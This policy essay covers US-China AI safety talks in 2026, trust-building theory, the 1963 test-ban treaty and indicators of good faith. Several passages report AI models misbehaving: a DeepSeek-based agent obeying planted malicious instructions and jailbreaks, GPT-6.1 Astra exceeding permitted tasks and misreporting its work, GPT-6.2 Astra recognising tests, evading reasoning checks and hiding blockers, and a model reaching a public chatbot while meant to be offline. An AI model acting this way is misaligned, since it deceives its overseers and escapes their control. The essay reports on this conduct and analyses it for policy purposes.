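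The Chinese ambassador, Xie, spoke at the same dinner. ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026) reports that he called for more cooperation in trade, science and technology, but its summary of his remarks doesn't mention testing. Its summary of Bessent's speech also changed his "best practices" into something closer to testing standards or norms. The difference matters to Chinese experts such as Cai, who are wary of rules written in Washington, because both countries might have to follow a standard, while a practice is something one can simply describe to the other.

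On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days later.

The next day Bessent told CNBC about the understanding on human involvement in military decisions. VOA noted that it appeared in no written statement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent called the understanding one of the trip's major achievements.

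Beijing described the meeting differently. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua's report that Xi told Trump the two countries should prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control". Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* says the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems. The two accounts are compatible, but a Chinese official who kept to Xinhua's wording would not be bound by Bessent's.

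Even Bessent's version leaves much open. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Monitoring would be difficult because an outside observer usually can't tell whether an officer thought about a machine's recommendation or simply approved it.

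Nine days before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent had said he expected an exchange of testing practices, but reports of the meeting do not mention one. Officials may have discussed it privately or left it for the next round of the AI dialogue. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), a report from Taiwan that names no source, says both sides had confirmed that round for 27 November and were preparing it through their trade talks. It is unclear whether the November round took place.

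The US and Chinese militaries have agreed on rules for encounters at sea and in the air, while the AI dialogue has not published any rules. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that officers met in Shanghai in the same week as the Shenzhen summit. They reviewed how both sides had followed the rules that year and chose topics for 2027. Another military group had met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communication. These meetings don't prove that the two armed forces trust each other.

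### How each side uses tests against the other

While the two governments were discussing cooperation, both were also using safety findings to criticise the other's models.

In September 2025 CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, published a comparison of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones. CAISI found that agents built on one DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. When testers used a common method of getting around safeguards, the same DeepSeek model answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, against 8 per cent for the American models. CAISI also compared the models' costs and counted how often they repeated what it considered misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.

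The security findings are useful, and Chinese testers could try to reproduce them because DeepSeek lets anyone download its models. But the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the evaluation as proof that American AI was dominant and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". A Chinese official could easily conclude that CAISI was helping American companies win customers. If CAISI later offered to share its testing methods, that official would have reason to ask whether they would also make Chinese models look bad.

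China has done something similar. According to Tsinghua CISS, China's national vulnerability database classified a flaw in Anthropic's Claude as a deliberately planted backdoor, and Alibaba then said it would ban internal use of the model. Calling the flaw deliberate was an accusation about Anthropic's intentions, which testing the software alone could rarely prove.

By then American officials were considering extra security reviews of Chinese models. Bessent had raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI companies after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came unexpectedly close to the best American models. China's Commerce Ministry responded that such demands showed double standards and AI hegemony.

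These disputes make it harder for either side to believe that an offer of shared testing is sincere. If Washington can use a poor safety score to keep a Chinese model out of a market, Beijing will want a say in how testers produce that score. Yuyuantantian made this complaint directly, saying the United States was trying to turn its own "safety boundaries" into default rules for the world.

The American suspicion is about theft. Officials who believe Chinese companies have copied American models through distillation will ask whether Chinese testers might learn something else worth copying. Chip controls make both suspicions worse, because Beijing sees the American government proposing joint safety work while trying to hold back China's computing power.

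Some former American officials value the talks as a source of intelligence. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, who said dialogue lets Washington see what China is doing, understand its vulnerabilities and perhaps learn how to exploit them. This is a sensible reason for the United States to attend, but it also gives China good reason to send people who will reveal little.

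### Whether the steps are substantive

Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua, told Lim and Kok that the incident system could become the first mechanism between the two countries specifically for AI crises. In his view, it requires only an acknowledgement that both countries are vulnerable, not strategic trust. Contact points and agreed categories of incident could help officials establish the facts before they assume hostile intent.

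Several Americans take a similar view. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency, even though the September summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown's CSET, said the United States could influence China by honestly showing what it was observing. The Center for American Progress, which quoted her, wanted American officials to open the September talks with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face incident and to answer Chinese questions about it. That would have been a real disclosure about an American failure, though investigators had already published much of it.

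Supporters can also point out that the dialogue continued after the distillation accusations, and that the November summit took place three days after new chip restrictions. In 2022, by contrast, China had suspended several dialogues over a visit to Taiwan. Beijing's willingness to keep talking in 2026 is some evidence that it wanted the contact. But it also wanted lower tariffs, and the same officials handled both subjects, so it might have continued the AI talks only for the sake of trade.

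The view that the steps are mostly for show also has support on both sides. An article published by Tsinghua CISS criticises Beijing for not setting out a clear public agenda, which has left the United States to shape much of the discussion. It warns that strategic competition could overshadow the dialogue unless both governments align their policies with their stated aims. This criticism is stronger than Yuyuantantian's because it also targets China's own government.

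Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls under Biden, thinks Beijing sees American interest in talks as a chance to win concessions that would help it catch up. Domino Theory reports that he would combine a narrow safety dialogue with tighter export controls. In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that it is very difficult for them to take aggressive action together because they value AI for global competition.

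Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more room to approve these discussions, an explanation that fits much of the record. Bessent had said in May that the lead was also the reason Beijing wanted to talk. If both are right, the talks depend partly on the size of the gap and could become harder to sustain as Chinese models catch up. Washington's willingness to meet would then be stronger evidence that it feels safe than that it would restrain itself.

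Nearly everything the two governments have done so far is consistent with both building trust and only signaling it, because none of it required either government to delay a model, admit a hidden failure or let the other side check a claim. An official whose trust started at 0.30 should still have been close to that level at the end of November.

Some of the people involved think this is too much to ask of the first few meetings. Fudan University published an assessment of the May summit that put a shared understanding of bottom lines and continued dialogue ahead of immediate breakthroughs. George Chen, a partner at the consultancy The Asia Group, said of the New York talks that "the substance will come only after mutual trust is built". In Kydd's model the order is closer to the reverse, because each side learns to trust the other by watching it give something up. If both governments wait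 for trust before they share anything of substance, they could meet for years without finding out whether trust would be justified.

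## Whether testing cooperation makes continued racing look acceptable

Two governments could exchange test protocols for years and learn little about each other without doing any harm. Critics who say that such exchanges legitimise racing think they could be harmful, because visible cooperation could weaken the demand for real limits and so prolong the race.

### Three ways cooperation could weaken restraint

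Cooperation might relieve public pressure if people who worry about an AI race see officials from both countries discussing safety, conclude that somebody is dealing with the problem, and stop asking their representatives to act. A pollster could test whether cooperation lowers support for limits by telling half of a sample about a testing exchange, then asking everyone whether governments should slow AI development.

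People might also start to treat a tested model as a permitted one. A test measures what a model can do, but somebody still has to decide whether that is acceptable. If nobody sets a limit in advance, completing the test can become the only requirement. Evidence for this would be a model that goes into use despite bad results or gaps in the testing, while officials defend the decision by saying that experts tested it.

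Talks might give leaders political cover for refusing binding limits, because they can present the talks as the responsible alternative. But a leader who would have refused anyway, without political damage, does not need that cover. Critics would have to show that the leader was close to accepting a limit, or that refusing would have been more damaging without the talks. Private records are better evidence of this than speeches.

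### Kennedy's initiative in 1963

On 10 June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, President John F. Kennedy gave a graduation speech at American University. He asked Americans to re-examine their attitude to the Soviet Union and announced that talks on a complete ban on nuclear tests would soon begin in Moscow. He also promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Five days later Nikita Khrushchev welcomed the speech and said he was halting production of strategic bombers.

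Moscow then dropped its objection to United Nations observers in Yemen, and Washington dropped its objection to full status for Hungary's UN delegation. The two governments agreed to set up a hotline. In August they signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty with Britain, and in October Kennedy approved the sale of American wheat to the Soviet Union. The sociologist Etzioni (1970), in *The Kennedy Experiment*, treated the episode as a partial test of the theory that one state's conciliatory gestures lead others to reciprocate.

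The sequence fits Osgood's strategy well, but the early steps required little sacrifice. Both countries had finished large series of atmospheric tests in 1962 and had no urgent need for another. It is also unclear whether the speech made a difference, because the missile crisis had frightened both leaders and they might have looked for an agreement anyway.

The treaty banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It allowed underground tests as long as no radioactive debris crossed the testing country's borders. Talks on a complete ban had failed largely because Washington wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory and Moscow had offered no more than three.

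American military leaders worried that even the partial ban would weaken the country's weapons programme. To win their support and the Senate's consent, Kennedy promised extensive underground testing, well-funded weapons laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric testing, and better monitoring of Soviet tests. The Senate then approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

That bargain is the best historical evidence for the legitimation argument, because Kennedy committed his government to continued underground testing to secure an agreement with its rival.

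### What happened to testing afterwards

The US Department of Energy and Russia's atomic energy ministry have each published a list of their country's nuclear tests. These are the approximate yearly averages, excluding American tests held jointly with Britain.

| Period | American tests a year | Soviet tests a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1951–58 | 24 | 10 |
| 1959–60, an informal moratorium | 0 | 0 |
| 1961–62 | 53 | 69 |
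| 1964–70, under the treaty | 45 | 16 |

Critics and defenders of the treaty can both find support in the testing record, depending on which earlier period they use for comparison. After the treaty, both countries tested less often than in 1961 and 1962, when they were making up for the moratorium. But the United States tested almost twice as often as it had in the 1950s, and the Soviet Union about one and a half times as often. About two-thirds of each country's Cold War tests came after 1963, roughly 680 American and 490 Soviet. The United States used underground tests to develop warheads for missiles that could each strike several targets.

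These figures show that testing continued, but not that the treaty was the cause. Without the treaty, the two countries might have carried out just as many tests, with more of them in the open air.

### Myrdal's charge against arms control

Alva Myrdal led Sweden's delegation to the Geneva disarmament talks for more than a decade. In her 1976 book *The Game of Disarmament*, she argued that the superpowers negotiated mainly over measures that left their own arsenals intact, then presented the results to the rest of the world as progress. She saw the two rivals as partners in this, since each benefited when the other also avoided serious limits.

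Public opinion moved as her argument would predict. The historian Paul Boyer, in a 1984 article on American attitudes to nuclear weapons, reported that 64 per cent of Americans named nuclear war as the country's most urgent problem in 1959, and only 16 per cent did in 1964. He thought the treaty had contributed to this drop by putting the explosions out of sight, which created an illusion that the danger had diminished. He also named other causes, including the Vietnam War, which became the focus of many activists.

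Some of the relief was justified. Parents had campaigned against testing because radioactive fallout was getting into milk, and the treaty largely solved that problem. According to the UN's scientific committee on radiation, the average person's yearly dose from fallout peaked in 1963 at 0.11 millisieverts, about a twentieth of the dose from natural sources. It later fell to about 0.005, even though France and China kept testing in the atmosphere for years.

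Defenders also point out that Washington and Moscow joined the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1968 and agreed to the 150-kiloton limit in 1974. The partial ban made these agreements easier to imagine, though it is difficult to say how much it contributed. The partial ban's signatories declared in 1963 that they sought an end to all nuclear tests, but a treaty banning them did not open for signature until 1996 and has never entered into force.

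Myrdal's accusation is therefore about half right. The superpowers did preserve what they most wanted, and the public did lose interest. But to prove that the partial ban was harmful overall, she would need to show that a complete ban was possible in the 1960s and that the partial one hindered it.

Both sides had stopped testing from late 1958 until 1961 without a treaty, so a complete halt was conceivable. In 1963, however, the two governments still disagreed about inspections, and Kennedy had to make large promises to the military to get even the partial ban approved. A complete ban would probably have failed in the Senate that year. The argument that the partial ban displaced a complete one is stronger for the years after 1963, when the public no longer worried about fallout and put less pressure on either government to ban the remaining tests.

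### How safety tests can serve as cover

Critics of the AI industry call a similar practice "safetywashing", which means presenting ordinary progress, or superficial work, as progress on safety. In a 2024 paper of that name, Richard Ren, Steven Basart and colleagues found that models with greater general capabilities scored better on many safety benchmarks. A developer could therefore announce that its new model was safer when it had only made the model more capable.

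If Washington and Beijing exchanged scores on benchmarks like these, both could report improving safety for as long as they raced. The exchange would mislead the public even though both governments reported their scores truthfully.

Some people who want to halt frontier development think safety testing has limits that better benchmarks would not fix. Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart argued in a 2024 paper that a test can establish a minimum for a model's capabilities but not a maximum, because testers may have failed to find the right instructions. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares add that tests on a model too weak to escape human control cannot establish how a model strong enough to escape would behave. They think developers who got this wrong would have no second attempt.

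Recent results give these doubts some support. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, showed more signs of recognising tests than the earlier GPT-6 Astra. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of the model's safety documents, Mowshowitz also highlights OpenAI's finding that the model was better than its predecessor at evading some checks on its written reasoning. Most of the two models' alignment scores were similar. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading and harder situations to arise over time, so he reads the similar scores as a sign that alignment is falling behind.

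He also praised OpenAI for plainly reporting several of the bad results. Critics learned about the problems because OpenAI published them, and a company that wanted only a good reputation could have left them out.

The same release is a partial example of "tested" coming to mean "permitted". According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), the model reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, a threshold in OpenAI's own safety framework. On a set of recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its software, the model ran code of its choosing in 53.5 per cent of attempts, against 31.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. It was also the first model OpenAI had released that met the "High" level for helping to improve AI systems. OpenAI sold access to it at 20 per cent below its predecessor's price.

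OpenAI did respond to the results. It tightened the model's restrictions so much that the model became less useful than its predecessor for permitted cybersecurity work, and it built a central system that can stop the model's tasks. None of the models solved the 15 hardest challenges set by an outside testing firm. The release shows that crossing a serious threshold need not lead to a halt, but the tests may still have had an effect.

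### Trump's refusal at Shenzhen

Governments can also use testing to deflect criticism of continued racing. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* describes the American review of new models before release as "nominally" voluntary, and the United States has no federal law on AI. If Washington described that review to Beijing and heard about a Chinese equivalent, each government could tell its critics that it already had a system its rival took seriously, even though neither had agreed to withhold any model.

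On 19 November 2026 Donald Trump told the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that required care (Daily Jagran, 2026). He also said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" it. He and Xi Jinping planned to discuss AI, among other subjects, when they met later that day, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. China's foreign ministry recorded that Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence" at the meeting, but EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the ministry's account described no specific safety mechanism.

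A critic could cite the president's conduct as a strong example. Within a day he had rejected controls, called for care, and held cooperative talks with the rival whose progress is a main argument against controls. The next day Bessent told CNBC that competition with China would not affect the understanding about human involvement in military decisions, which he said had "nothing to do with competition", AsiaOne reported. An official who treats the two as separate can cooperate with China without reconsidering the competition.

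But the timing counts against the claim that the talks caused the refusal. Trump had already rejected calls to slow frontier development and written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" on social media before the September summit and before the two governments announced their dialogue. He was still resisting curbs when Xi visited the White House on 24 September, according to the headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). At Shenzhen he defended his position by citing the technology's promise and America's lead, and did not present the talks as a substitute for regulation.

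The talks might still have made Trump's refusal to regulate easier to defend. Without a meeting with Xi to report, he might have faced harder questions about what he was doing instead. Nobody outside his government can check this yet.

There is also little sign that the summit satisfied people who already wanted limits on AI. A few days later, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning that humanity could lose control of AI. VOA reported that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared the essay and called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, adding that this "can't wait until 2027". But Ansari follows the subject closely, so her reaction may not reflect that of the less attentive people the legitimation argument is mainly about.

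That week's news also showed plenty of open rivalry. Shortly before the summit, the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, promising to act together against theft and smuggling of the technology. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that a Chinese spokeswoman objected to closed groupings, and that the incident channel the two leaders had agreed on in September was not yet working. The dialogue was too limited to convince an attentive reader that the race was over, though a more impressive dialogue could be more misleading.

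### Whether the race needs an excuse

Defenders of testing cooperation reply that governments will race with or without it. Recent history partly supports them. American and Chinese officials held no formal talks on AI risk for about two years after 2024, and developers in both countries kept releasing stronger models. In the race models discussed earlier, each side speeds up because it fears losing or wants to win, and neither motive depends on public approval.

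This reply shows that a lack of dialogue doesn't produce restraint, but the critics' claim is about what happens when restraint becomes possible. An exchange could make no difference in an ordinary year but do real harm in the month after a serious accident, when frightened legislators are considering a pause and officials assure them that the testing dialogue is enough to manage the risk.

They also reply that tests can produce reasons to stop. A legislator who wants to limit a model needs evidence that it is dangerous, and often only a test can supply that evidence. This fits Barnett and Thiergart's argument. If tests can establish that a model has a dangerous ability but not that the ability is absent, they can justify restricting a model but can't reliably justify approving it.

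### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

Test results can lead a company to cancel a release. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 for ChatGPT and Codex, its programming tool, but said on 28 September that it had dropped the plan because the model had not met its standards in internal tests.

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes went beyond the task it had permission to do without checking with the user, and sometimes failed to report accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in these respects (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Jain also told the Wall Street Journal that it did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but the newspaper's report did not name them, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*.

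The problem came partly from the new model's improved persistence. Earlier models tended to give up when a task became difficult. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes the company as having to choose between persistence and keeping the model within its authority. A benchmark that measured only completed tasks might have counted the new model simply as progress.

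OpenAI's pause in training that month was a separate decision. On 20 September a different model, which was supposed to be working offline, found a way to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring of the training run, not a planned test, raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. It then paused training and some other uses of its most capable models.

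OpenAI gave up a release because of what its tests found, even though it was in the middle of an intense race. That is good evidence that safety tests are not always for show, but the company kept racing. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, days before its rival Anthropic was due to list on the stock market. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had recently resumed training its most capable systems after cutting off their internet access.

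GPT-6.2 Astra also had a fault similar to one of the reasons OpenAI shelved its predecessor, GPT-6.1 Astra. It was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "Blocker Deception". This does not prove that OpenAI lowered its standard. The fault may have been less serious than in GPT-6.1 Astra, and the company said it was investigating the cause. But OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and judged the results, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the model had improved enough or the pressure to release something had grown.

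The decision is even weaker evidence of how rival governments would act. OpenAI was already selling GPT-6 Astra, so it lost perhaps two months of revenue from an improved version. It also had a commercial reason to be careful, because customers don't want software that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did. A government that stopped a military or intelligence project could lose something it thought vital to national security, with no assurance that its rival would stop too.

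Governments might also react differently to different findings. Even an untrustworthy government has a selfish reason to hold back a model that ignores its instructions, because the model is a problem for whoever uses it. But a model that obeys its instructions and is extremely good at breaking into foreign networks is an asset to its owner and a danger to everyone else. A high score on the isolated-network test could lead a company to restrict public access and an intelligence agency to ask for a copy. OpenAI's decision is relevant to the first kind of finding but provides almost no evidence about the second.

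### Whether there was restraint to displace

Whether an exchange makes things worse depends on what would have happened without it. Let *p* be the chance that the two governments would have adopted real limits anyway, *d* the share of that chance that the exchange destroys, and *g* the chance that the exchange brings about limits where there would otherwise have been none. The exchange makes restraint less likely if

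*p* × *d* > (1 − *p*) × *g*

Suppose, using invented figures, that the exchange removes 30 per cent of any existing chance of limits and has a 3 per cent chance of creating limits that would not otherwise exist. If the existing chance is 5 per cent, the exchange takes away 1.5 percentage points and adds about 2.9, so it is worth having. If the existing chance is 40 per cent, it takes away 12 points and adds 1.8, so the critics are right that it does more harm than good.

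At the end of 2026 there was probably little restraint for a testing exchange to displace. Trump had repeatedly rejected controls. Xi had called for laws, monitoring and emergency systems, but had not publicly offered to slow Chinese development. The leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for a slower pace, which neither government had adopted. The concern that an exchange would make continued racing look acceptable is therefore a weak reason to oppose one now.

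A grave accident or a new president could quickly make limits much more likely, and a testing exchange that had been mildly useful could then become an excuse for avoiding them. Governments are more likely to prevent this if they write the terms before they know whose model will be affected.

### Terms that would reduce the risk

The most useful term would be an if-then commitment of the kind RAND lists, with the threshold and its consequence agreed before the test. Crossing the threshold would trigger a halt that lasts until someone justifies ending it. The halt should also cover use inside the company. When OpenAI's model reached the Critical level, the company itself decided which safeguards were enough.

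A result below the threshold should not count as clearance. Governments could require testers to list the dangers they did not examine and any signs that the model recognised the test. Each government could also name an official who must approve the model's use and give reasons beyond the fact that it was tested, which would make it harder for that official to shift responsibility to the testers.

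A deadline would also help. The signatories of the Partial Test Ban Treaty promised to pursue a complete ban but set no deadline. Washington and Beijing could set a date by which they must adopt limits or publicly explain why they have not. Letting the whole exchange lapse if they miss it, including the incident channel, would put more pressure on them, but they might then lose a useful contact during a crisis. It would be safer to make the incident channel permanent and let only the testing exchange lapse.

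Each government should also publish whatever it promises at home to win support for the exchange. Kennedy's commitment to continue underground testing was public, so senators and voters knew what the deal included. If a government secretly promised to expand its military AI programme in return for the defence ministry's consent, it could take credit for cooperation while speeding up its own development.

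All of these terms would make an agreement harder to reach, and governments that want only to exchange documents may refuse them. An agreement without them is probably still worth having while limits have little political support, provided its supporters describe it as an exchange of documents and keep asking for the limits.

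## What later conduct would separate trust-building from display

Two governments can announce the same testing exchange whether they hope to build trust or only want credit for talking. The difference appears, if at all, in follow-through, meaning whether either side observably changes what it does after the exchange. For example, if a rival's testers find that a government's new model can escape from a test network, that government could delay the model, repair it, or thank the testers and carry on as before.

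### What makes an indicator useful

An indicator is an event that observers watch for as evidence of a government's intentions. A useful indicator is much more likely to occur if the government is trustworthy than if it is not. Meetings, joint statements and handshakes are poor indicators because trustworthy and untrustworthy governments both readily agree to them.

Outsiders should also be able to see the conduct. If Beijing privately warned Washington about a dangerous fault in a Chinese model, a few American officials would have good reason to trust Beijing more. But legislators and voters wouldn't know about the warning, and legislators can block a policy of restraint.

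Observers should name the indicator before the event and set a date for it. Otherwise supporters of an exchange can search the record afterwards for anything that looks like good faith, and sceptics can do the same for bad faith. Suppose there are eight possible signs of good faith, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of appearing within a year for unrelated reasons, such as a software fault that delays a release. The chance that at least one appears that year is 57 per cent.

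Naming indicators in advance lets a government stage the conduct its rival is watching for. The best indicators are hard to stage even for a government that knows them.

### Eight indicators

These eight proposals follow from the theory and the cases. The dates are suggestions, and several are counted from the first real exchange of test material, which is not publicly known to have happened.

| Indicator | What to observe | By when | Why it discriminates | How it could be faked or misread |
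|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unflattering results | A government gives its rival a bad result on one of its own unreleased models | Within a year of the first exchange | The rival could use the result against it, so a government that mainly wants a good reputation would hold it back | The sender picks a harmless fault or an old model |
| A changed release | A developer delays or alters a named model and cites a finding from the exchange | Within three months of the finding | A government trying to win the race gives up part of its lead | The developer would have delayed anyway, or keeps using the model internally |
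| An independent repeat | The rival or an agreed third party reruns a reported test on the same model and publishes whether the results match | By the end of 2027 | A government that doctored its result risks exposure | The host supplies a weaker model, or honest differences in method look like cheating |
| An early incident report | One government tells the other about a serious incident before the other side or the press discovers it | Within days of the first such incident | The sender gives up its chance to hide a fault | The sender reports only what is about to leak, or stays silent because nothing has happened |
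| Capable testing bodies | Testers get staff, money and the legal power to demand access and hold back a model | In each country's next annual budget | A government that wants nothing to slow its developers has reason not to create such a body | The money goes into promoting domestic companies or building cyber weapons |
| Survival of a quarrel | A scheduled AI meeting goes ahead | Within three months of a serious dispute | A government that uses the talks for leverage is more likely to suspend them | Both sides keep meeting for the sake of trade |
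| Growing steps | Each answered step leads to a more sensitive one, for example from protocols to results and then to checked results | Two larger steps within 18 months | An untrustworthy government tends to stop once a step endangers its advantage | Meetings multiply but share nothing new, or a patient cheat waits for higher stakes |
| Rules for the state's own models | A published rule applies the agreed tests to military and intelligence models | By the end of 2028 | A government planning to exploit its rival would least want to slow these models | Secret exemptions |

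A release changed in response to shared test results is probably the best single indicator of trust-building, because the change takes time, which a racing government values most. Such changes are also rare, since testers must first find something serious. Capable testing bodies are much easier to observe, but they are weaker evidence because even an untrustworthy government wants to know whether its models are safe to use.

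If a legislature funded testers, a company delayed a product and a security ministry reported an accident, these would be fairly separate pieces of evidence, at least in the United States, because different people make those decisions. In China the Communist Party could direct all three, so Americans should be slower to count them separately.

### When keeping a promise proves little

None of the eight indicators is simply that a government kept its word, because a record of kept promises can mislead. Some scholars had noticed that states comply with most of their treaties, although treaties rarely punish violators, and had concluded that enforcement mattered little. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied that states often comply because their treaties require little more than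 they would have done anyway.

An agreement is deep if it makes a state act very differently from how it would have acted otherwise. A deep agreement gives each side more to gain by cheating, so states need stronger penalties to sustain it.

An observer who counts only kept promises can miss the larger change in conduct. Suppose one government already tests nine of its ten most advanced models for cyber abilities, promises its rival to test all ten, and does. Another tests two of its ten, makes the same promise, and raises the number only to seven. The second government has broken its promise, but it now tests five more models than before, while the first tests one more.

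The same problem would arise if Washington and Beijing exchanged testing practices exactly as Bessent described, because neither would have had much reason to break that commitment. Full compliance with a three-month delay would be much stronger evidence of trust.

Depth is hard to measure because nobody can observe what a government would have done without the agreement. Both sides could make this easier by recording their plans beforehand, including which models they expect to test and when they expect to use them. A government could include delays or releases it never intended, but it would have to do so before it knew what the tests would find.

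Failure to comply can also be misread. Abram and Antonia Chayes, the lawyers whose work Downs and his colleagues were answering, argued that states often break agreements because the terms are vague or because they lack the capacity to comply. A government might promise to report test results and then find it has no officials who can produce them. Its rival would need to know something about that government's institutions before calling this bad faith.

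### What a government does at home

Most signals in theories of trust are actions states take toward or with each other. Some political scientists have recently argued that domestic decisions can also build trust, and that such decisions have an advantage when rivals are deeply suspicious. In Kydd's model, a trustworthy state hesitates because its rival might exploit its restraint. A domestic decision may carry much less of this risk, because how much it helps or hurts the state depends less on what the rival does.

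Between 1985 and 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev released dissidents from internal exile, eased restrictions on Jewish emigration and began to open up politics and the economy. These steps were drastic by Soviet standards, but Washington could not exploit them as it could have a one-sided cut in missiles. They increased Western trust in Soviet intentions.

The illustrative payoffs used earlier show how this works. Let *b* be the share of a decision's payoff that a state settles at home, where it gets the same benefit as if its rival had cooperated. Suppose a trustworthy state is certain that its rival will race. Then:

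- holding back is worth 4*b* + 0(1 − *b*) = 4*b*
- racing is worth 3*b* + 2(1 − *b*) = 2 + *b*

Holding back is better once *b* exceeds 2/3, even though the state doesn't trust its rival at all. An untrustworthy state gets 3*b* from holding back and 2 + 2*b* from racing, so it prefers to race at every value of *b*, unless it expects a large enough reward later for deceiving its rival. A refusal also becomes more informative, because a state can't easily blame fear of exploitation for refusing a reform that its rival could hardly exploit.

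The domestic decision must be independent of foreign rivals and also one that trustworthy governments are more likely to make. A new speed limit is almost completely independent of foreign rivals, but it reveals nothing about foreign policy. The link between the decision and trustworthiness only has to be moderately strong, and the decision need not reflect liberal values. American officials warmed to Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, after he cracked down on Egyptian communists in 1958, because they took it as a sign of whose side he might be on.

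For AI laws, these two conditions conflict. A law that makes developers test whether a model can escape human control is highly independent, because it benefits the country whatever its rival does. But a government determined to win the race would want that law too. A law that keeps dangerous models out of use until developers repair them is more revealing, because such a government would resent the lost time, but its value depends heavily on whether the rival's developers stop as well. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Trump has made much the same objection, insisting that regulation would hold back American innovation and help China take the lead.

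A duty to report accidents, or a testing body with the power to demand access, falls between these laws. Neither usually slows a developer much, so a rival can gain little from them. But both create officials who know about dangerous models and can object to them, which a government planning to take reckless risks might prefer to avoid. Adopting either is probably only modest evidence of trust-building, but a government can do it without waiting for its rival.

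A government's motive for a domestic rule can also be unclear. China's early AI regulations focused on political control of what models could say. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, reports that Chinese regulators now worry more about what models can do, as agents become more common. American officials would learn more from rules that address this newer worry, though a party that wants control over everything would have reason to regulate agents even if it were not concerned about safety.

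### Who can test models in the two countries

CAISI, still the US government's main testing body, received $10 million in fiscal 2026, as it had in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, put its annual budget at $15 million, against almost $90 million for Britain's AI Security Institute. The two American figures may cover different years or include different funds. By either figure, Britain spends several times as much, although American developers released 59 notable models last year and British developers released one.

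A House committee unanimously approved a bill that would give CAISI $20 million a year and make it permanent in law. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks it will eventually need about $100 million. Michael Kratsios, the White House's top science official, agreed at a hearing that it could use more money, and said the government struggles to recruit testers who could earn far more at private companies.

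CAISI also has little power. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that it cannot license a model or stop a release, and tests the leading companies' models under voluntary agreements. An executive order in June 2026 set up classified tests of models' cyber abilities and encouraged developers to give the government up to 30 days of access before release, but this too is voluntary. The same month, officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publishing its evaluation reports while they implemented the order.

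Staff changes have made matters worse. In April the White House forced out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. In November Sean Cairncross, the official who had carried out the June order, lost his job. According to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, a person familiar with the change said Cairncross lacked the credentials for the work and his successor has them. Replacing him could improve American testing, but a Chinese official preparing for talks would have to start again with somebody new.

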